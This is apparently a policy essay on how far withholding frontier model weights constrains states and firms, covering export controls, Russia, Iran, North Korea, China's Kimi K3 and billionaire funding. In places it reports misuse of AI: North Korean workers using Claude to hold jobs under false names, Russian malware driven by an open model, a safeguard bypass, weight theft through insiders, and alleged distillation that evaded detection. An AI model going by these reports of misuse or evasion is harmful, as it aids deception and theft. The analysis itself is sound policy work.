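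Their pessimism about the future is harder to test. In June, Jonas Geiping, a researcher in Tübingen, said that Mistral had "fallen far behind". Four months later, it was within a few points of K3. The company has since raised €3 billion and wants a gigawatt of computing capacity by 2030, but its larger rivals already train with several hundred thousand chips or more, according to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*. In October, the chips Mistral had bought with its previous round of funding were only about to arrive. A state with such a company could probably stay about a year behind the leaders. To overtake them, it would need many times the money and would depend on a supply of chips that the US government can cut off.

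### Eighteen days in June

The US government exercised its control over access to American models on 12 June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order gave no details of the security concern. The company believed that officials had learned of a way to bypass the models' safeguards.

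The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that a particular export now needs a license and doesn't require the department to publish a rule first. Such letters usually concern particular customers with possible links to weapons programmes, so Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. It applied to every foreigner, including those living in the United States, because American law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. It even applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, the company shut both models down for everyone.

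Graylin and Rosenwasser note that the United States had applied export controls to the chips that train AI models, but never before to a model itself. Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, in a letter obtained by Reuters, warned that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted some trusted partners from the restrictions on Mythos. It lifted the controls altogether in a letter dated 30 June, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

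The interruption was short and Anthropic's other models stayed available, but it alarmed friendly governments because they had done nothing to provoke it. India had joined Anthropic's cyber-defence programme only weeks before. TCS, India's largest computer services company, had announced a partnership that included 50,000 licenses for its staff the previous week, according to Das and Aryan (2026), in *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI*. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) describes subsequent proposals for an Indian AI fund of $5 billion a year, which would be about seven times the close follower's budget and a fifth of the leader's.

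Woodward and Rogoyski compare the episode to satellite navigation. Until 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, and even after that it could have denied the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own navigation systems. A national model appeals to governments for the same reason. They may accept worse performance to get a system that nobody abroad can switch off.

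It is less clear that mid-sized states need to train their own model for that purpose, since a government that wants a dependable model can download K3 or Large 4 and run it at home. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of suitable computing for government and vital services at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. A state that trains its own model also still depends on chip suppliers. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the Indian software company Zoho, wanted more research at home but didn't want the government to spend tens of billions of dollars on it. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic halts access to new AI models after US order* (2026), he pointed out that the necessary chips were restricted too.

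Europeans disagreed along similar lines. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted an "Airbus moment", with joint European investment in models and chips. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could never build a competitor to Mythos and should secure access through contracts and credible trade threats. Researchers quoted in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* say most European firms still put performance ahead of national control.

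The order may also have made weights harder to withhold in the long run. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* expects some countries to turn to Chinese models. Others will fund their own, and several of those will be open. Mistral published Large 4's weights on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. A Mistral executive had argued that nobody could easily cut off a model once copies had spread across the internet. That is reassuring for a ministry in Paris, but it would be equally hard to cut off the Russian intelligence officers whom Lutnick wanted to keep away from Mythos.

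### Russia

Russia has the money to match the close follower's yearly budget. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that tracks military spending, estimated that Russia spent $149 billion on its military in 2024, more than 200 times that budget. Sber, the state-controlled bank that leads Russian AI development, made a profit of about $17 billion that year. Russia doesn't publish a budget for its hacking units.

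Russia's known supply of chips is modest. Before the full invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the internet company Yandex had built three supercomputers with about 3,800 of Nvidia's A100 chips, the generation before the H100. Since then Russia has relied on intermediaries. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 advanced Dell servers to Russia in five months. The servers and related goods were worth about $300 million. That model of server holds eight AI chips, so the shipments would have contained nearly 8,900 chips of roughly the H100's generation.

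If one Russian developer had all 8,900 chips in one place, it could do the computation of K3's assumed 90-day run in about 200 days. The experiments are a bigger problem, because the close follower's research and development would take 19 months on 20,000 chips and three and a half years on 8,900. The developer would finish sooner by waiting for better methods. If the computation needed fell threefold a year, it would finish soonest by starting in about 15 months, and would have its model 26 months from now. If the computation fell tenfold a year, it would need 16 months, including the wait. On the same assumptions, matching the best models of late 2026 would take 3 to 5.5 years. These figures assume that the Russian team is as good as Moonshot's and can't get more chips.

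The first assumption is doubtful. Russia's digital minister said in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the total, had left the country that year and not returned. Yandex lost more specialists when its Dutch parent company sold the Russian business in 2024. The parent renamed itself Nebius, kept more than a thousand employees abroad and now rents AI chips to Western customers.

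Russian companies can still train large models. In November 2025 Sber published the weights of a preview of GigaChat Ultra, which the bank says it trained from scratch. The model has 702 billion parameters, 36 billion of them active. If it used as much data as Kimi K2, the run took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than K2's pretraining. That would be roughly level with SK Telecom's training compute and far below K3's. Yandex built YandexGPT 5 Pro on weights from Alibaba's Qwen, which is cheaper than training from scratch.

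Russian hackers have made the same choice. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team found malware that used an open Qwen model on the website Hugging Face to generate commands for searching and copying files on the victim's computer. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to a hacking unit of Russian military intelligence. Although Russia had 8,900 smuggled chips, a small Chinese model that anyone could use was apparently enough for the hackers.

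### Iran

Iran would find the cost harder to bear. SIPRI estimated its military spending at $7.9 billion in 2024, and a close follower's programme would take about 9% of that. A determined government could still afford it, but chips and safety would be worse problems. No public report describes a large cluster of modern AI chips in Iran, and the American rule of November 2026 makes it harder for an Iranian company to rent one abroad.

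Any cluster Iran built on its own soil would be a target. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, including one under a mountain, and Israel killed at least 14 nuclear scientists. A data center drawing 30 megawatts is far easier to find than a laboratory, and its experienced engineers might be few enough to identify individually. Iran has strong universities, but many of their best graduates go abroad and stay there.

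Iran's developers have mostly adapted foreign models. Dorna, a Persian-language model from the company Part, uses the weights of Meta's Llama 3. In March 2025 officials presented a prototype of a national AI platform built on open-source software so that it would work even if Iran lost its connection to the global internet. Iranian hackers also use American services. Google said in January 2025 that they used its Gemini model more than any other state-backed hackers it was tracking.

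### North Korea

North Korea's economy is worth only about $30 billion a year. The US State Department put its military spending in 2019 at $4 billion or more, around a quarter of the economy. But the regime's hackers stole $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, enough to pay for the close follower's programme almost three times over. About $1.5 billion of the stolen money came from a single theft from the exchange Bybit in February.

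Most of that money already has a use. UN experts reported in 2024, citing a member state, that hacking paid for about 40% of the country's weapons programmes. Those programmes are the best evidence that a poor state can sustain an expensive technical project. North Korea started its reactor at Yongbyon in 1986 and tested a bomb 20 years later, after a famine that killed hundreds of thousands of people. The first explosion was weak, but by 2017 the country had carried out six tests, the last more than a hundred times as powerful as the first. ICAN, a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, estimated that North Korea spent $642 million on them in 2021. That figure is little more than an informed guess, because it assumes what share of the military budget goes to nuclear weapons, but it is close to what a follower's model costs in a year.

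The comparison is weaker for supplies. North Korea mines its own uranium and learned to produce plutonium from it at home, but it can't make advanced chips. UN sanctions have also banned selling it computers and other electrical equipment since 2017. At the price implied by the Russian shipments, about $270,000 a server, a cluster like K3's would cost around $700 million. The regime could steal that much in a year. It would still have to buy 2,500 servers through front companies without any of the sellers, shippers or banks noticing, and find engineers who had run such a cluster before.

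Frontier models also keep improving, so a model that took 20 years to build could not compete with the newest ones, whereas a bomb built in 2006 still works as a deterrent. Waiting does help a state that wants one particular capability, since the price of that capability keeps falling. But by the time North Korea could train a model like K3, K3 itself would have been free to download for years.

Meanwhile, the North Korean regime uses AI models that others have built. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that North Koreans had used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at large American technology companies under false names. Their pay goes to the regime, and some of them seemed unable to write basic code or communicate professionally in English without Claude.

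### Training, theft and adaptation

Those false employees earn salaries, but they could also steal weights, and using an insider is the cheapest way to do that. American prosecutors said in June 2025 that one set of schemes had placed North Korean workers at more than 100 companies. AI developers presumably vet the people who handle weights more carefully than most employers vet their staff. The Bybit thieves instead compromised a developer's computer at a company that supplied Bybit's wallet software, then changed what Bybit's staff saw when they approved a transfer. Copying terabytes of weights unnoticed is a different task, but getting in takes similar skills.

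Russia's record is stronger. Its foreign intelligence service broke into Microsoft's corporate email in late 2023, and Microsoft said the following March that the hackers had also accessed some of its source code. Iranian groups have more often relied on weak passwords and unpatched equipment. France and several of the other states with legal access to chips also have capable intelligence services, but the United States could cut off their chip supply if it caught them stealing an American model.

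| | Training a model like Kimi K3 | Training the best models of late 2026 | Stealing weights | Adapting published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that can buy chips | Almost done in France; a year or more elsewhere | About a year in France, longer elsewhere | Possible for some, at great political risk | Already common |
| Russia | About 16 to 26 months | 3 to 5½ years | Plausible | Already done |
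| Iran | Probably more than 2 years | Many years | Possible where security is poor | Already done |
| North Korea | Probably more than 2 years | Many years | Plausible, especially with an insider | Easy |

The last column has the most evidence behind it. Of the 25 national model projects in the CNAS index that disclose which weights they started from, 14 used Llama. K3 runs on two servers, which any of these governments could afford to rent and even North Korea could smuggle in.

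When one developer withholds its weights, states that can buy chips must wait four to seven months before they can run an equivalent model themselves. In the meantime, they can pay to use the original, unless the US government repeats its order of June 2026. The three sanctioned states face the same delay and can shorten it only by theft or by deceiving an online service. Withholding weights might not constrain Russia at all if the developer's security is weak.

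If every developer able to build a frontier model withheld the weights, this would only delay France, as long as Mistral kept its chips and staff. The other states in its group could fall on either side of the two-year line, depending mostly on how quickly they could assemble a team. Russia, Iran and North Korea would take long enough to train a model that withholding would constrain them. Russia and North Korea are also the two most likely to steal the weights, so whether withholding would hold them back depends more on the developers' security than on the cost of training.

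## Major powers: China under export controls, and the United States

Withholding weights doesn't keep the United States government away from frontier models, because most frontier developers are American companies. The government can buy access, test a model before its public release, or give the developer orders. In June 2026 it made Anthropic cut off foreign users, and *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reports that the government initially told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners. If every company refused to cooperate, the government could still pay for its own programme, since the leading developer's budget of $25 billion a year is about 2.5% of American military spending.

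China also has money and engineers. Moonshot alone raised $2 billion in May 2026, which would cover the close follower's budget for almost three years. But China lacks a secure supply of advanced chips, because the United States has been trying since 2022 to stop it from getting them.

### What Chinese companies may buy

An October 2022 rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security required a license to export to China any chip that was fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia kept selling there by making the H800, which calculated as fast as the H100 but exchanged data more slowly.

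A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security closed that gap with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023. The rule replaced connection speed with performance density, or computing power per unit of chip area, as a test (Mondaq, *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, 2023). It also extended the license requirement to 43 countries to stop buyers from routing shipments through third parties.

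The controls also make it harder for China to produce its own chips. They restrict sales of manufacturing equipment, and in December 2024 the Commerce Department tightened controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI processor, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal report, puts China at least ten years behind the United States in making the best chips. Huawei, which makes China's most powerful AI chips, planned to produce about 750,000 units of its latest chip in 2026, far fewer than Chinese companies wanted.

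President Trump relaxed the policy in December 2025, announcing that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which calculates about as fast as the H100 and has more memory. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) reports that the department considered applications case by case from January 2026, and that the chips were to pass through the United States for laboratory tests and would presumably incur a 25% tariff there.

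By the end of May, the agency had approved 879,000 H200s and comparable AMD chips, out of 3.4 million that companies had requested, according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). That would be enough for 44 clusters the size of the one Moonshot reportedly used for Kimi K3. Few seem to have been delivered. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that none had arrived by May, and that a Commerce official said in July that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

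Chinese companies also get chips that are illegal to sell to them. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is suspected of diverting chips to China, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). It has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, and American authorities have confirmed a criminal investigation. Several large clusters in China run on smuggled hardware, including Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. Industry insiders told the Wall Street Journal that these clusters fall far short of what Chinese developers need for training.

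Export controls raise costs even when they fail to stop a shipment. In August 2026 Moonshot signed contracts to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's Blackwell B300 chips. The contracts valued each server at 13.5 million yuan, or about $2 million, roughly four and a half times the American price. The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts* relays these details from a Bloomberg report on documents filed with Beijing regulators. At that valuation, the 2,500 servers in a 20,000-chip cluster would be worth about $5 billion, compared with a little over $1 billion at the American price.

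### The rental gap and the Remote Access Security Act

For Chinese companies, renting chips abroad was easier than smuggling them in. The October 2023 rule barred exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not expressly mention foreign data centers that bought the chips and rented out their computing power. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top importers of advanced AI chips.

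In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden administration framework that could have limited such rentals. The rule had also introduced an export control on model weights, which the agency formally removed in November 2026, National Law Review reports. The June order against Anthropic therefore remains the main example of the US government restricting a model itself.

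The agency confirmed on 31 May 2026 that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies also needed licenses to receive advanced chips, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Its November 2026 rule addressed rentals, and the rule's customer checks and size threshold also matter to covert groups. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for American-owned buyers, whose exemption depends on monthly reports.

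The agency now maintains that its 2023 rule barred these rentals all along. That claim is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice to the contrary, or with its support for the Remote Access Security Act, which would explicitly extend export controls to remote access. WilmerHale takes that support as a sign that the agency thought it needed a new law. Representative Michael Lawler introduced the bill in 2025. The House has passed it, but it will lapse unless the Senate also passes it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. For now, the rental rule relies on an older law, and a court might find that this law does not cover computing services.

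ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that chips rented abroad supply about a fifth of China's AI computing power, and a third of its computing power in clusters large enough for frontier training, equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. In its model, China's frontier computing power falls a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028 for every ten percentage points of rented computing power that the rule stops. The rule would therefore have to stop roughly half of the rented computing power to produce the six months in the title.

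ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative, and the outcome depends largely on enforcement. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose which videos to show. That exemption could be large, because the operator of the two biggest sites in Johor, Malaysia, earns 69% of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk thinks is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The rule also doesn't yet cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. But three sites in Johor have about 94% of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at locations linked to Chinese tenants, so inspectors would know which sites to check first.

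Some effects came quickly. The Information reported that Moonshot had cancelled a $150 million deal to use B300 chips in Indonesia, according to Exame's *Chinesa Moonshot AI cancela acordo de US$ 150 milhões para acessar chips* (2026). Moonshot has not confirmed the cancellation. At $4 per chip-hour, $150 million would have rented about 4,300 chips for a year.

However, stopping a single run like K3's would be difficult. K3's reported 20,000 chips are less than 2% of the rented pool and about 0.6% of the computing power in China that ChinaTalk considers suitable for frontier training. A national shortage mainly reduces the computing power left for experiments, larger runs and paying customers.

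### From DeepSeek-V3 to Kimi K3

Chinese models have stayed within months of the best closed ones throughout this period. The table gives the closest available comparison for each model. Only the government institutes' figures come from controlled tests of that model.

| Model | Released | Basis for the comparison | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | GPT-4o from May 2024, on DeepSeek's own tests | About 7 |
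| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | OpenAI's o1, on DeepSeek's own mathematics tests | 1–4 |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | Epoch AI's average for open models, January to May 2026 | About 4 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | AISI's short cyber tasks | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | CAISI's tests of general ability | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Dean Ball's impression from agentic coding | About 4–6 |

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia could legally sell to China until late 2023. V3 therefore showed a weakness in the first version of the export controls, but it is little evidence about the later ones. R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, came closest to the US frontier. It matched OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering hard problems. OpenAI had previewed o1 in September 2024 and released the full version in December. But by the time R1 appeared, OpenAI had announced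 o3, which did much better, so its lead over DeepSeek was larger than the two companies' released models suggested.

The tests differ too much to show whether the lag has grown or shrunk since 2024. The lag has stayed at seven months or less while the United States tightened its export controls several times. That counts against any claim that the controls would keep China years behind, but nobody knows how close Chinese models would have come without them.

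K3 surprised analysts even given this record. According to Gordon, they had not expected a Chinese model as strong as Anthropic's Fable 5 until early 2027. Moonshot AI concedes in its announcement, however, that K3 trails both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Gordon reports the company's claim that K3 competed with Fable 5 and "substantially outperformed" GPT-5.6 Sol, but that claim was about one task, optimizing the low-level programs that run on AI chips. In early assessments cited by The Decoder, K3 was level with Claude Opus 4.8, the model below Fable 5.

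### How Moonshot built K3, and what Washington alleges

Moonshot AI attributes K3's results to better methods as well as size. The model's 2.8 trillion weights include 896 "experts", or sub-networks, of which it uses 16 at a time. Moonshot says this design, better training data, and changes to how the model handles long texts and passes information between its layers produced a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency over K2. Moonshot measured that gain itself, and no outsider has confirmed it. Late in development, an early version of K3 also did most of the team's chip-level optimization.

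The hardware is more disputed. Alibaba reportedly supplied 20,000 Nvidia chips, and it contests only their type. A cluster of H800s that Alibaba bought before November 2023 would have been legal. Blackwell chips would have been more than twice as fast, but using them in a cluster in China would have broken American rules.

In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of using chips it wasn't allowed to have. He wrote that the company had acquired servers with GB300s, another kind of Blackwell chip, and had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build K3, using an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions would be on the table. Semafor's *US says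 China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* reports that Washington called the alleged theft "industrial-scale".

Kratsios published no evidence, and neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). The contracts for 32 B300 servers later gave his claim about banned chips some support by showing that Moonshot was able and willing to use such hardware. But Moonshot signed them in August, after releasing K3, and they covered 256 chips, barely 1% of the reported training cluster.

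ChinaTalk reports that an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, suggests that six leading models from four Chinese companies show signs of having been developed on Blackwell chips, which the companies could only have rented or smuggled. K3's design is weak evidence of this, because Moonshot trained it to store its weights in a four-bit number format that Blackwell chips can calculate with directly and H100-class chips can't. Moonshot says it chose the format because it works on a broad range of hardware. Other manufacturers' newer chips also support it, so the format doesn't prove that Moonshot used Blackwell chips.

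The release dates limit how much K3 could have gained from distilling Fable. Anthropic released Fable 5 in early June, switched it off on 12 June and could not offer it abroad again until the end of the month. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. Moonshot therefore had under three weeks to query Fable, which was too late to affect pretraining but perhaps enough to improve the last stage of post-training. Distillation from older Claude models could have contributed more. In February, Anthropic had attributed 3.4 million unauthorized exchanges to Moonshot.

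Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, called K3's results "impossible to explain through distillation alone", according to The Decoder. The Wire China (2026) reports that K3 overtook Fable 5 within a day of its release on a widely watched ranking of models that write code for web pages. A model that only imitated Fable 5 would be unlikely to beat it, but a single ranking of web page coding is narrow evidence.

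### Two readings of the same model

Some people take K3 as proof that the controls failed and that China can now replicate frontier models by itself. Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind argued that the controls and much of the investment in American data centers rest on the assumption that computing power determines capability. She thinks a small laboratory with good judgement can greatly reduce the computing power it needs. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, similarly said at the World Economic Forum in early 2026 that being unable to simply add computing power "forced us to focus on fundamental research and efficiency".

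Others think K3 shows how much China still relies on American chips and perhaps on answers from American models. A week before the launch, analysts at SemiAnalysis had called Chinese laboratories "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". The firm's founder, Dylan Patel, praised K3 afterwards but pointed out that Chinese companies could easily rent chips abroad. K3 still trailed the two best American models, so it did not strictly refute SemiAnalysis's claim.

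The claim that export controls failed is separate from the claim that China trained K3 independently, and evidence for one can weaken the other. If Moonshot trained K3 on rented or smuggled Blackwell chips, it got around the controls but still depended on American hardware. If it used older chips that Alibaba had bought legally, Moonshot's methods deserve more of the credit, and better enforcement would have made little difference. Those chips would also have been Nvidia's. Nobody has yet shown that a Chinese company can train a model near the frontier on Chinese chips alone.

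There is better evidence that the chip shortage slows Chinese companies down. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the Wall Street Journal that research, and especially releasing new models, had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly for lack of computing power. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers soon after it released K3, and in October it apologized for limiting use of an updated version, K3.1 Pro. Since mid-November, DeepSeek has limited the length of documents its chatbot accepts, to free up chips for training.

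Rationing is weak evidence by itself, because any company can run short after a popular launch. The engineers' accounts are stronger evidence, though they spoke anonymously and said shortages were only part of the explanation. If they are right, the controls delayed China but did not prevent it from training strong models. That is also consistent with a company finding 20,000 chips for one model and then struggling to meet demand for it.

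### What would settle the dispute

DeepSeek's next flagship model, V5, may soon provide the most direct test of whether Chinese developers can train frontier models without Nvidia chips. According to the Wall Street Journal's sources, DeepSeek has been training it on Huawei's Ascend chips. If DeepSeek does most of the training on them and V5 comes within four to seven months of the best closed models, the case for independence will be much stronger. If V5 arrives late, performs poorly or turns out to have needed Nvidia chips for pretraining, dependence will look more likely.

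One success would not solve China's chip supply problem. Even if each of the 750,000 chips Huawei planned for 2026 equalled an H100, they would replace less than two-thirds of the computing power that China rents abroad. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant interviewed for *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026), says Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia's chips, but he thinks domestic supply could start to catch up in 2027. Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, expects the controls to help Chinese chipmakers by giving them the whole home market. The restrictions could therefore delay China in the short term while eventually making it less dependent on foreign chips.

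The rental rule will provide a second test if someone measures how well it works. If Chinese companies rent far less computing power after February 2027 and their lag in capability then grows, American chips were keeping the lag small. If the lag stays the same despite the drop in rentals, better methods matter more than the total supply of chips. Models released in early 2027 will be weak evidence, because their developers will have trained them largely before the rule could have much effect. A steady lag would also not be informative if Chinese companies had moved their rentals to front companies in Europe or the United States, which insiders say they are already exploring.

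It is easier to test whether distillation explains Chinese progress by looking at one skill at a time. A Chinese company can't copy answers from a model it can't query, so the useful cases are abilities that American developers withhold even from paying customers. One is building exploits, where Z.ai's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected defenders could use. Unless Z.ai had access that nobody has reported, this is some of the best evidence for independent progress. More cases like it would weaken the argument that China catches up mainly by copying.

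Moonshot could settle much of the dispute over Kratsios's claims about K3 by publishing a log of the chips, chip-hours and sources of training data it used. But it has little reason to publish a log that could lead to sanctions, and Kratsios has published nothing that others could check.

### The verdict for China

Withholding American weights delays China by about four to seven months. It makes little difference whether one leading developer withholds them or all do, because the best American models are already private and China's laboratories are still only that far behind. If the rental rule added the full six months that ChinaTalk suggests, the delay would be 10 to 13 months, well short of the two years that count as a real constraint. The actual delay would probably be shorter, since a lag in computing power causes a smaller lag in capability.

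The delay could also be shorter than the measured lag, which runs only to a model's release, because the Chinese government can use a domestic model before its developer publishes it. China is also one of the few states that could carry out the most demanding operations to steal weights. If it stole an American company's new model soon after the model was finished, withholding the weights would not constrain China.

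Chip supply would still limit what China could do with a stolen model, because serving millions of people or thousands of agents at once takes far more hardware than running a single copy. It also limits China's chances of taking the lead in AI. In ChinaTalk's model, China's computing power suitable for frontier training equals about 3.6 million H100s, twice what OpenAI alone has, but Chinese companies would have to pool it to use that advantage. Withholding weights and controlling chips therefore constrain China in different ways, and the chip controls probably constrain it more.

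China's laboratories matter most to everyone else because they release open models. A terrorist group, a ransomware gang or a sanctioned state has to wait four to seven months for an open model, mostly because Chinese companies take that long to catch up. American companies use these models too. Cursor built a coding agent with Kimi, and DoorDash gives simpler tasks to Kimi K2.6, according to Gordon.

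The chip controls may even encourage open releases. Ball attributes most of Beijing's tolerance for them to its failure to take AI's risks seriously, and the rest to a lack of computing power for serving customers. A company that can't run its model for everyone who wants it can publish the weights and let them run it on their own chips. If he is right, the rental rule will give Chinese developers another reason to publish weights, even as it slows their work on the models. Xi Jinping praised open-source AI the day after K3's launch, but in the same speech he warned about the pace of AI's advance. His government has since drafted export controls that could stop the most capable weights from leaving the country.

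## Billionaires and private firms

Moonshot, with its roughly 300 employees, is a private company as well as part of China's AI industry. Private firms and their owners can afford to train a frontier model more easily than any other class of actor except the major powers, yet lists of AI threats often leave them out. Seger and colleagues named large technology companies and well-funded start-ups among the few who could train one, but debates about misuse usually focus on terrorists, criminals and hostile governments, and treat companies as targets of theft. RAND, for example, ranks the attackers who might break into an AI developer on five levels. The argument over weights also assumes that the developer withholding them is trustworthy, since withholding doesn't limit the developer's own access to the model.

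### Who could pay for three years

The close follower's budget adds up to $2.1 billion over three years, and the leader's to $75 billion. That is enough for the capabilities of 2026. Frontier costs grow 2.4-fold a year, so an owner who wanted to keep pace over those three years would need about $6.4 billion to stay a close follower or $229 billion to match the leader.

In March 2025 Forbes counted 3,028 billionaires with a combined $16.1 trillion, or $5.3 billion each on average. Great fortunes roughly follow a power law, in which the number of people above a threshold falls by the same proportion whenever the threshold doubles. Fitting one to that average gives

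people with more than x billion dollars ≈ 3,028 ÷ x^1.23

The formula predicts about 10 people above $100 billion and Forbes listed 15, so it undercounts the very richest.

Most of these fortunes are in shares, often in one company. If a tenth of a typical fortune is cash or assets that can be sold quickly, a person needs $21 billion to have $2.1 billion available. The one-tenth figure is a guess.

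| | Close follower, $2.1 billion | Leader, $75 billion |
|---|---|---|
| People whose whole fortune would cover it | About 1,200 | 15–25 |
| People whose liquid wealth would cover it | About 70 | Elon Musk at most |
| Companies whose yearly profit exceeds the yearly budget | Several hundred | About 20 |

Companies have other uses for their profits, and capital spending is straining the finances of even the richest. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

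A large shareholder can raise far more than the cash he holds by selling shares or borrowing against them, but he can hardly do so in secret. Musk sold about $23 billion of Tesla stock in 2022, the year he bought Twitter, and under American law he had to report each sale within two business days. A founder with the right reputation can also raise money from investors. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a product. That would cover the follower's budget for more than four years.

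### xAI

Musk founded xAI in March 2023 with eleven researchers, most of them from leading laboratories. Seventeen months later the company released a test version of Grok-2. xAI had trained it on only about 15,000 H100s, and by some standards it was already among the most capable models, according to Fortune (2024). If the training run took 90 days at $2 per chip-hour, as assumed for Kimi K3, it would have cost about $65 million.

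xAI then built Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 chips in Memphis, five times as many as Moonshot reportedly used for K3. StorageReview reports that construction took 122 days and that training began within 19 days of the first racks arriving. Built In adds that xAI doubled the number of chips in another 92 days. By September 2025 the site also had about 30,000 newer chips and drew around 300 megawatts, as Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, estimated. The speed records come from xAI and its suppliers, who had reason to advertise them, but nobody disputes that the cluster went up unusually fast.

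xAI raised about $42 billion in under two years: $6 billion in May 2024, another $6 billion that December, $10 billion in mid-2025 (half of it debt) and $20 billion in January 2026. When it announced the last round, the company claimed computing power equal to more than a million H100s (xAI, 2026). Epoch AI puts the figure at 600,000 to 700,000, less than half of what OpenAI had.

It is fair to say that xAI reached the frontier a little over two years after its founding, though the exact timing depends on the test. Grok 4 led several independent rankings when it came out in July 2025. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for investors filed after SpaceX bought xAI, claims that Grok matched the frontier on a set of expert science questions within two years of its first release, and that this was faster than other leading developers reported. That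 claim rests on one benchmark, chosen by a company selling shares.

Keeping that position cost more. SpaceX disclosed that its AI division, which includes the social network X, spent $12.7 billion on capital projects in 2025 and $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The division had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025, on revenue of $3.2 billion. Little of that revenue came from Grok. Excluding X's advertising, xAI's annualized revenue was about $500 million at the end of 2025, according to Sacra.

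Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent xAI's data centers. That is more than SpaceX's AI division took in during the first quarter of 2026, based on the revenue figure in Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). Musk evidently found it easier to acquire chips than to find customers for his own model.

### Inflection and Meta

Inflection started a year before xAI, with an equally distinguished team. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, set it up in 2022 with Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman, and it raised about $1.5 billion. In March 2024 it announced Inflection-2.5, which it said came close to GPT-4, then a year old, with 40% of the training computation. But the company had no business that could pay for the next model. Less than two weeks after the announcement, Suleyman, Simonyan and most of the staff left for Microsoft, which reportedly paid Inflection about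 $650 million, mainly to license its models.

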